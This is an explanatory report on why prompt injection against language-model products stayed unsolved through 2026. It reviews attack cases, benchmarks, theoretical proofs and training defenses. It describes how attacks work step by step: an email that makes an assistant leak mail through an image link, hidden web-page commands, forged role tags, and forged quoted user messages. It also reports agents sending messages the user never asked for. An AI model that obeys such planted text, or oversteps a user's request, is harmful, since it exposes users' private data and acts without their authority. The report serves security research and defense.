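# Why prompt injection stayed unsolved from 2022 to 2026: the competing explanations

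## Prompt injection and three explanations for its persistence

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a language model act against the wishes of its user or developer. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies have built them into search engines, email clients, programming tools and personal assistants, which constantly read text written by strangers. A stranger who puts instructions into a web page, email or file can sometimes get the product to carry them out.

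Security researchers described prompt injection in 2022, and by December 2026 nobody had found a complete fix. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days through the same flaw. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to browse, send email, run code or pay. A few weeks later, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) still ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications.

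There are three competing explanations for why prompt injection stayed unsolved. The separation explanation is that models do not separate instructions from data. The commercial explanation is that companies gained more from releasing agents than from securing them first. The evaluation explanation is that weak tests made failing defenses look sound and misdirected work on the problem.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

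A developer who builds on a language model writes a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate what follows into French, and the application adds the user's text to the end. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers built products on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, simply by joining strings of text. Later products have more parts but work in much the same way. The developer's rules, the user's request and the content of any page or file the model opens all reach it in one sequence of text pieces, called the token stream. Developers add markers to show who wrote which part, but the markers are also tokens, and the model gives them weight only because it has learned to.

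An agent can act on a misplaced instruction. Willison's running record of the subject, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a January 2026 attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant.

1. The attacker sends the victim an email with instructions in its body. This takes nothing more than the victim's address.
2. The victim asks the assistant to summarize recent mail.
3. The application fetches the messages and places their text in the token stream, next to the victim's request.
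4. The model takes the attacker's sentences for part of its job and gathers content from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones.
5. The model writes an image link that points to the attacker's Google Form, with the gathered content packed into the link.
6. The application tries to load the image. That request delivers the content to the form, and the form stores it.

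Superhuman restricted which sites images could come from, but it allowed Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms. The company treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly but places the text in material that the model reads while working. The attack also depended on a combination of abilities that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three almost by definition. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

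The trifecta is a rule of thumb about data theft, though, and an attacker who wants to delete files or move money may not need all three properties. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, made this point at a conference in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, he said research had already shown attacks working with only two.

### Discovery and naming

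The earliest documented report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI security company told OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it. OpenAI had therefore known of the problem for more than half a year when it released ChatGPT that November.

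On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva wondered whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison, who is often credited with the term, gave the credit to that user (Willison, 2025), who had used it four months before him. The term did not catch on until September. That month Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, would follow instructions in the text instead. It did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". His post also describes what may be the first defense to fail publicly. Goodside suggested putting the outside text in a strict quotation format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it.

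Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. He wanted to be confident that he could secure software exposed to it before he shipped any.

Until then, the attacker was mostly someone typing into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) separated the attacker from the user and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant with tools for search, email, an address book and memory, and attacked two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming tool GitHub Copilot. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant read the address book and forward the email to the contacts in it, whose own assistants could then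 pass it on. In another, Bing Chat followed instructions hidden from human visitors to a web page. Bing Chat's filters caught some attacks typed into the chat window but missed the same attacks when they came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on prepared material and did not measure how often they worked. They reported that their attack on code completion lost much of its effect inside larger programs. But they established that an attacker needs no contact with the victim's system, so every page, file and message an agent opens is a possible way in.

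### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining a fixed command that looks up a user to whatever the visitor typed in the name field. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a command. The database runs that command as if the website's developer had written it, even if it deletes a whole table.

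Parameterized queries stop this. The program writes the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database looks up whatever the visitor typed as a name and never runs it as a command. The developer does not have to guess what attackers will try, and repeated attempts do not improve an attacker's chances.

In September 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with separate slots for instruction and input. Attacks placed in the input slot still worked. By April 2023, he had come to think that this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

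The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fuller argument for that view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a safeguard can separate instructions from data in a database because the database runs instructions and stores or compares data as different operations. A language model only computes the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Filters that detect attacks, training that ranks instructions above data, and marks that label the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

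David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks this one cannot, so he advises developers to limit the damage with conventional code, for example by restricting an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

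The argument is convincing about what the architecture lacks but less conclusive about what training could make up for, so David C says only that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. One of the mathematical results that bear on the question is a 2026 proof about separating instructions from data. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, yet Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that a drive-through cashier will serve the burger and ignore the customer's demand for the contents of the cash drawer. They also think general protection is impossible with today's models, but they concede that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. Much of the dispute depends on the answer.

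### How researchers measure attacks and defenses

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent still completes with a defense in place, also matters because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test set for both that later studies took up. It has four simulated settings, and the researchers pair every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there:

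| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attack text sits where a stranger could put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, code checks the mock mailbox or bank account to see whether the message was sent or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The set has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

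A single success rate can hide large differences between attacks, settings and models. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best attack in one comparison succeeded in 47.7% of scenarios. It presented the attacker's task as something to finish first and addressed both the model and the user by name. When it used a wrong name, the rate fell to about 23%. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal, which required two unrelated misdeeds, never succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as they did at other tasks, so a low rate can reflect an incompetent agent instead of a sound defense.

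The most effective defense tested was a tool filter. Before reading any outside text, the model picks the tools the task requires and then works with only those. An agent asked only to read email cannot send any, even if an email contains instructions to do so. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. It does not help when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the scenarios, or when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need.

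The tool filter is an early, partial example of a defense outside the model. Such defenses use ordinary program code to limit what an agent can do, regardless of how injected text affects the model. Defenses inside the model rely on a model's judgment, and include prompting, training and a second model that screens the text.

An attack's success rate depends as much on how hard the attacker tries as on what is being tested. A static attack is written in advance without regard to the defense, while an adaptive attack changes in response to it, often over many tries. Even a crude adaptive attack, picking the best of four phrasings for each AgentDojo scenario, raised the success rate by about 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any one attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks.

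### Three facts to explain

"Unsolved" covers three separate facts. One is that nobody found a complete fix, meaning one as reliable as parameterized queries are against SQL injection. In 2025 Willison criticized vendors whose filters supposedly catch 95% of attacks, writing that this is a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose emails get past a filter 5% of the time can keep sending them until one works.

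Another explanation is that companies kept releasing vulnerable products. Willison listed fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the models remained just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Companies that acknowledged the flaw then released agents that operate a web browser.

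Finally, people repeatedly trusted defenses that then broke. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Each explanation easily accounts for one fact. If models cannot separate instructions from data, there will be no complete fix. If companies benefit from releasing products early, vulnerable products will keep appearing. If the tests are weak, defenses will look good and then fail. With some stretching, each explanation also covers the other two facts. For instance, someone who favors the separation explanation can say that companies released flawed agents because waiting would have been pointless. The general record therefore cannot decide between the explanations, and a fair test needs cases where they lead to different predictions.

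### What each explanation predicts

The strongest form of the separation explanation is a claim about worst cases. Training can make a model ignore most injected instructions, but the attacker can choose from endless wordings after the defender has finished, and nothing in the token stream can force the model to treat a sentence as having no authority. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Fogel made a similar point at the June conference, saying that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between the developer's prompt, the user's query and retrieved content. Ordinary program code has such boundaries, so defenses outside the model should hold. They should also make an agent less useful, because much of its value lies in acting on what it reads. And they will miss attacks that only change an answer, such as a hotel listing written to make the model recommend that hotel.

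The commercial explanation is that even careful, well-informed companies have reasons to skip known precautions. These precautions contain the damage, but an agent that keeps asking for permission, or cannot send mail after reading a stranger's message, is harder to sell. Companies also have less incentive to act because much of the harm falls on users and incidents have been few. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues wrote that the race to integrate AI was outpacing guardrails and safety evaluations. In an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from studies of the Challenger disaster to describe how organizations that skip a precaution and get away with it come to mistake their luck for safety.

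SQL injection is a useful precedent because it persisted for years despite having a clean fix. According to David C, the attack was known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. The lack of a fix therefore cannot fully explain why insecure software reaches the market.

Nasr and colleagues give the best statement of the evaluation explanation. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err, learned over a decade that a defense can't be trusted until it has been tested against adaptive attacks with ample computing power. Researchers working on language models then neglected this lesson. Many teams reused fixed collections of old attacks or ran generic automated attacks without adapting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice strictly worse than evaluation in their field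 ten years earlier. To explain why the problem persisted, and not just why people were overconfident, the argument must also assume that better defenses were within reach and that researchers didn't look for them because tests falsely showed attack success rates near zero. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument, since finding out that a defense fails does not by itself produce one that works.

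| | Separation explanation | Commercial explanation | Evaluation explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses inside the model | Stop most known attacks; adaptive attackers still get through | Improve greatly wherever a company pays for the work | Fail if built against static attacks; hold if built against adaptive ones |
| Defenses outside the model | Hold, at a cost in utility | Hold, but companies leave them out or switched off | Look stronger than they are until someone attacks them adaptively |
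| Companies that wait | End up with the same weakness or a reduced product | Release a clearly safer product | Gain only if they use the time to attack their own product |
| Progress once testing improves | More failures come to light; success rates level off above zero | Little, unless customers or regulators act on the results | Success rates fall and stay low, even against new attackers |

The most damaging result for the separation explanation would be a model that reads everything in one stream, has no limits outside it, and still withstands skilled attackers who can adapt for months. There are hints of this. In June 2026 Willison reported on a challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The challenge tested only one secret in one set-up, so it does not show that the model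 resists prompt injection in general. Willison was impressed but still would not rely on such a model where an attack could do irreversible damage.

The commercial explanation would be much weaker if a rich company held a product back, worked on the problem for a long time and still could not make the product safe. It would also be weaker if companies turned on costly outside limits by default before any incident or regulator forced them to. The evaluation explanation would be weaker if strong adaptive testing became routine and new defenses still failed as fast as the old ones did.

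Some results will fit more than one explanation. Suppose better testing brings an attack's success rate down from 50% to 1%. The evaluation explanation predicts a fall of that size, and the separation explanation is consistent with it. Telling them apart requires knowing whether further work can eliminate the remaining 1%, and whether the rate stays that low against attackers the developer did not choose.

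## Can a language model separate instructions from data? Measurements and a 2026 proof

The separation explanation depends on the claim that nothing inside a language model keeps instructions apart from data. Researchers have tested this claim by measuring what models do and by examining their internal states. In June 2026 three independent researchers also published a proof that perfect separation is impossible in models of the usual design, but the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

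### The path of a stranger's sentence

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the model looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A token has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's rules or from a stranger's email.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at every position with a weighted sum of information from other positions. At the position where the model is about to write its next word or call a tool, the sum has two parts:

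update = weighted information from trusted text + weighted information from untrusted text

The layer passes on only a weighted total, and the model learns the weights in training. It can learn to give a planted command very little weight, but an assistant that gave all outside text a weight of zero could not summarize an email.

Role tags mark who wrote each part of the input, and many models use reserved tokens for them. If an attacker types the same characters into an email, a properly configured tokenizer encodes them as ordinary text, so the attacker cannot produce the real tag. The token stream then holds a reliable record of who wrote what. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a transformer (the design behind today's language models) would need only two layers to use this record correctly, by looking back to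 the latest reserved token and reading the role name after it.

But a model doesn't have to work that way. Edelman and colleagues put fake user messages into tool results, with imitation tags made of ordinary text. In one test, they drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of everyday jobs, so the only reason to refuse the attacker's task was where it came from. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded in 72.5%. In AgentDojo's office setting, Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's goal in 28.6% of cases when the real user asked for it and in 29.7% when the request came from a fake user inside a tool result. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, which a careful developer would prevent, so the figures apply to the models and not to finished products.

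Edelman and colleagues argue that models fail to separate instructions from data because of how they are trained. In ordinary conversations, user messages look like requests and tool results look like data, so a model can guess the role from style and almost always be right. Training therefore gives it little reason to rely on the tags that mark each role, and the guess fails only when an attacker makes the style and the tag disagree. If they are right, models have not learned the boundary, and better training might teach it. But in a small simulation of the training process, teaching a model to resist misleading content made it more vulnerable to misleading structure.

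Tags are also easier to forge than they need to be. For *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues gave models identical attack texts and changed only whether the tokenizer encoded the forged tags as reserved tokens or as ordinary text. In three of four model families, encoding them as ordinary text reduced the share of test cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool by 39 to 66 percentage points. Forged tags therefore work much better as reserved tokens, and whoever runs the server can keep attackers from using those tokens. Yet vLLM, a common program for serving models, encodes forged tags as reserved tokens. The standard fix covers only tokens that a tokenizer's configuration declares special. It leaves the tags around tool results forgeable in 33 of the 67 configurations that Zhan and colleagues found among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging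 Face, a site for sharing models.

### How well models separate the two

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed the first formal measure of separation. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, a task *s* and some data *d*, and add a short extra instruction *x*, the probe, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

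separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here *D* is any measure of how much two output distributions differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs would produce the same output either way and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues wrote probes with one-word answers that are unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. Utility is the share of probes the model answers when they are placed in the task. The practical score is the share of those answered probes that the model does not answer when they are placed in the data instead.

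The test set has 9,160 items. The nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. The table shows separation for five of them, with utility in brackets.

| Model | No special measures | Best prompt found | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% (79.2%) | 89.5% (83.2%) | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
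| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% (83.3%) | 62.6% (59.7%) | 93.3% (16.5%) |
| Gemma 7B | 56.9% (46.7%) | 56.9% (46.7%) | 96.4% (64.7%) |

More capable models were no better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, perhaps because it could do the task and answer the stray question at once. A prompt that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%. But GPT-4 had helped write the test set, and it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored.

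Extra training brought average separation to 95.5% in the seven models that Zverev and colleagues could train, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The loss of utility was common but not inevitable, since Gemma 7B improved on both measures. Zverev and colleagues suspect that a real solution needs a new architecture, though Gemma 7B's result is a reason to be less pessimistic.

The low scores in the first column also come from a somewhat unfair test. Zverev and colleagues put instructions in the developer's prompt and data in the user's message, but companies train chat models to do what users ask. All nine models are also now more than two years old. The most lasting result is that models failed to separate instructions from data even with no attacker present. The probes were harmless questions in plain English, and most models answered them even though they were part of the data.

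### Style against tag

A model might follow a planted command because it misidentifies the source, or it might identify the source correctly and follow the command anyway. Outputs alone can't show which happened. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the model's internal states instead.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a token's role from the model's internal activations. (These are unrelated to Zverev and colleagues' probe questions.) They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in system, user, reasoning, answer and tool tags in turn. Only the tags varied, so the probes could learn only the effect of a tag. In real conversations, user messages have both user tags and a user's style, so probes trained on them could not have separated the two effects.

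Ye and colleagues then ran the classifiers on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. With correct tags, the classifiers assigned the passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the classifiers assigned the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

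In a larger test that more closely resembled an indirect prompt injection, Ye and colleagues tagged user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the messages still registered as user text at 76% to 88%, and as tool output at less than 20%. Text that sounds like a user wrote it is represented inside these models in almost the same way as text with a user tag.

This confusion also predicts which attacks work. In one experiment, an attacker added text in the style of the model's own reasoning to harmful requests. Absurd arguments in that text worked about as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the text in ordinary prose and kept the argument, the attack success rate per request fell from 61% to 10%. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a file of passwords. They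 framed the same command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed in 2% of cases when the command registered least as user text and in 70% when it registered most. The link held even among framings that claimed the same role.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks by memorizing their patterns rather than by detecting where text comes from. That fits the history of defenses that stop old attacks and miss new ones. But the evidence is narrower than the conclusion, because the four models tested have 20 to 120 billion parameters, well below the largest systems, and the agent experiment used only gpt-oss-20b. Tags also have some effect on models, since forged tags become much less effective when the tokenizer encodes them as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues found that models use both style and structure, in proportions that vary by model.

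The study shows that four models did not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison, who wrote about the study in June 2026, took it to confirm the broader claim that models cannot make this distinction. The proof addresses whether any model could.

### The inseparability theorem

The proof comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. It starts from a security property that they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *s* be the developer's trusted instructions and *u* the untrusted text. Some of a model's outputs are control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The property requires that any two untrusted texts with the same meaning lead to the same control decisions:

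if u and u′ mean the same, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

A model may therefore refuse a request because of what it asks for, but its decision must not change because someone rewrote the request with look-alike characters, encoded it in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or added a meaningless string at the end.

The next step concerns how well anything inside the model could recover the source of a text. Suppose a detector sees one internal representation, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

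P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of representations. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the best detector is wrong half the time, to 1, when they never overlap and the best detector makes no errors. With a TV of 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, so even the best detector would misjudge one case in a hundred. Pant and colleagues apply this standard statistical result to trusted and untrusted text.

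The next premise is that the model must give some attention weight to untrusted text at the positions where it makes control decisions, or it could not respond to that text. Untrusted text is therefore always an input to the calculation that decides whether to call a tool.

Finally, there are endless ways to write the same thing, and training can cover only finitely many of them, so correct behavior on the training examples does not guarantee correct behavior on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared layers can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and therefore that no such mechanism can perfectly prevent prompt injection. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, in which a program's memory holds both code and data and an attacker gets the machine to run data as code. Engineers needed about three decades and many partial defenses to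 contain buffer overflows.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a failure rate of zero, but the rate can still be very small. For example, a TV of 0.999998 is below 1 and gives an error of one in a million. The formula does not give an attack success rate, since a detector may misjudge a harmless passage, and a model may ignore a command whose source it has misjudged. Pant and colleagues extend the bound to attackers who choose their text to minimize TV. They expect TV to fall as attackers get more resources, but they do not prove this or say how far it would fall.

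In practice, the success rate of attacks seems to depend heavily on the attack. In August 2026 Willison reported that a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic had made 720 attempts against three Claude models, in a mode where a second model checks each action, and that none had succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. One of the three models was Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues tested it without such a checker and found that it obeyed a fake user about as readily as a real one.

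A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's internal states after it has read the context. Pant and colleagues show overlap only for single embeddings, where it is obvious because words like "the" occur everywhere. They found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also appeared in users' messages. This doesn't establish the overlap the proof needs, because any sensible defense would judge a word in its context.

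They support the assumption by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's average internal states for 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. The distance between the two groups was greatest in layer 8 and then shrank towards the output. However, this distance is not TV, and two groups can be close by this measure without overlapping. The two-layer method from Edelman and colleagues gives reason to doubt that overlap is unavoidable. If attackers cannot forge the reserved tokens, a model could in principle attach the correct source to everything it reads. Pant and colleagues reply that attackers can forge the tags. That is true of many systems in use, but it depends on how the tokenizer is configured, not on the mathematics of attention.

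The last step also has a gap. Pant and colleagues show that finite training cannot guarantee the right behavior on every rewording, but they write as if this means some rewording must fail. A model could be consistent even if nobody can prove that it is. For example, a model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy their property perfectly.

Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires a model to treat texts with the same meaning alike, is different from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that obeys any planted instruction to forward the user's mail, however the attacker words it, satisfies the property and is completely insecure. The property can also be violated without any gain to an attacker, for example by an assistant that never obeys planted instructions but refuses a user's harmless request when it arrives in base64. The theorem bears on prompt injection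 only if a model already rejects a planted instruction in some wordings. In that case, training on those wordings does not guarantee that the model will reject others. Pant and colleagues tested five attack techniques on two small models and found no case in which a model complied. They acknowledge that the changes the attacks did cause, in the length and phrasing of the answers, do not violate the property in its strict form.

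The theorem does not cover designs that enforce separation. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, models that block attention from one to the other, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tools may run. They call *ASIDE* (2025), a model that gives instructions and data different embeddings, an early step toward such designs.

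A second impossibility result, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), has a similarly limited scope. It concerns programs that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If such a program gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the border of safety, because some safe prompts are arbitrarily close to that prompt. The argument doesn't apply to a filter that can reject a prompt outright.

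The theorem therefore adds little to what the NCSC's David C had already argued from the architecture. It is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from training alone, but it doesn't suggest that models can't become much harder to attack.

### Crafted inputs where there are no instructions

The argument about finite training would also apply to a system that takes no instructions. An image classifier only takes a picture and returns a label, yet adversarial examples, often altered in ways people cannot see, cause it to return wrong labels. More than a decade of research has not produced a complete defense. On this account, prompt injection persists because neural networks in general are vulnerable to crafted inputs, and confusing instructions with data is only one form of that vulnerability.

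The main evidence that Pant and colleagues offer for their theorem supports this rival account at least as well. That evidence is adversarial suffixes, meaningless strings that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to a harmful request. In 2023 researchers showed that such strings could make several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The request in these attacks comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions. The suffix therefore causes the model to make a bad decision about an instruction, not to mistake data for one.

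General fragility cannot be the whole cause, however. Finding an adversarial example usually takes a search, but many prompt injections are plain sentences that a person could write in a minute. The crow question and the framings Ye and colleagues used to hide their command needed no search. A missing or badly learned boundary explains these cases better.

If prompt injection persists because models lack a boundary between instructions and data, a model with a real boundary should resist even attackers who adapt. If general fragility is the deeper cause, that model should ignore plain planted instructions but still fail on inputs that attackers optimize against it.

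### Instructions that the user wants followed

The other rival account questions whether there is a fixed boundary between instructions and data. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to handle whatever a colleague requests by email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that such material is full of legitimate instructions, and that an agent that ignored them all could not do its work. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who is asking, what the user has delegated and whether the claims in the message are true.

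Someone might email an agent to ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the agent still has to find out whether the approval is real. Knowing that the text is data does not help with that.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short proof. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after every available check, but in one the approval is real and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must then pay with the same probability *p* in both. It pays the attacker at rate *p* and refuses the honest request at rate 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays only 10% of such claims also refuses 90% of the genuine ones. The argument applies to people as well as machines. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not prove indistinguishable pairs will always exist,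 because that depends on what the agent can check. A cryptographic signature or a question to the user would tell many of them apart.

Their experiments are less clear-cut than the proof. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two widely used classifiers for detecting prompt injection could hardly distinguish the versions. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. It also replied to 49.8% of the emails without that claim, so most of the unrequested replies came from the model going beyond the user's request, and few from the false claim.

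Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running the same model, and revise them after each failure. The revised emails got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and include it in the quoted part of the email. The assistant treated the quotation as the user's own words, a mistake that a model would not make if it reliably tracked the source of each text. Much of this result therefore supports the separation explanation, even though they present it as evidence for a different view.

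Clearer instructions from the user prevented some of the other failures. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for a task the user had authorized and for a message to an outsider that the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models sent none.

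The remaining problem is a claim that looks honest but that the agent cannot check. Better separation of instructions from data inside the model would not remove this problem. A program outside the model could remove it only by requiring proof or asking the user, and either would reduce some of the independence that makes an agent useful.

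## StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE: models altered to keep instructions and data apart

If prompt injection persists because models have no boundary between instructions and data, building one into a model should help more than other measures. Researchers began trying this in 2024. Some trained models to respect a marked boundary, and others changed how the network represents data. The best of these models ignored nearly all hand-written attacks, but attackers who had the models' weights still succeeded much of the time.

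### The same sentence as instruction and as data

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, use the sentence "Do dinosaurs exist?" as an example. When a user types it, it is an instruction, and the model should answer that dinosaurs are extinct. In a second case, a developer tells the model to write a Python function for whatever task the data describes. The data asks for a test of whether a number is prime, followed by "Do dinosaurs exist?" Here the question is part of the data, so the model should write the function without answering it.

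The same words can appear as an instruction or as data, so the model needs some other sign of how to treat them. The methods below use different signs and train the model to act on them in different ways.

### StruQ and the instruction hierarchy

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving a model its instruction and its data as two separate inputs, like the parameterized queries that stop SQL injection. Both inputs still end up in one token stream, but the developer controls the markers that separate them.

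1. An ordinary program puts the instruction and the data into a fixed template. Reserved tokens, which have no other use, mark where each part begins.
2. The program deletes any text in the data that could produce those tokens. It repeats this until nothing is left to delete, because removing one piece of text can create another.
3. The researchers prepare training examples. They leave half unchanged. In the other half, they add a second instruction to the data of every example that has any, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished.
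4. They train the model to give the answer to the genuine instruction every time, so it learns to ignore instructions that come after the data marker.

Ordinary code keeps the attacker from forging the marker. But the model learned from examples to follow the marker, so nothing guarantees that it will.

The original test used 208 tasks with outside data, and the planted text told the model to print a specific word. Against an undefended Llama 7B, the best hand-written attack succeeded in 96% of tasks. After StruQ training, no hand-written attack succeeded in more than 1%. The model's usefulness hardly changed. A judge model preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 67.6% of cases, compared with 67.2% without the defense.

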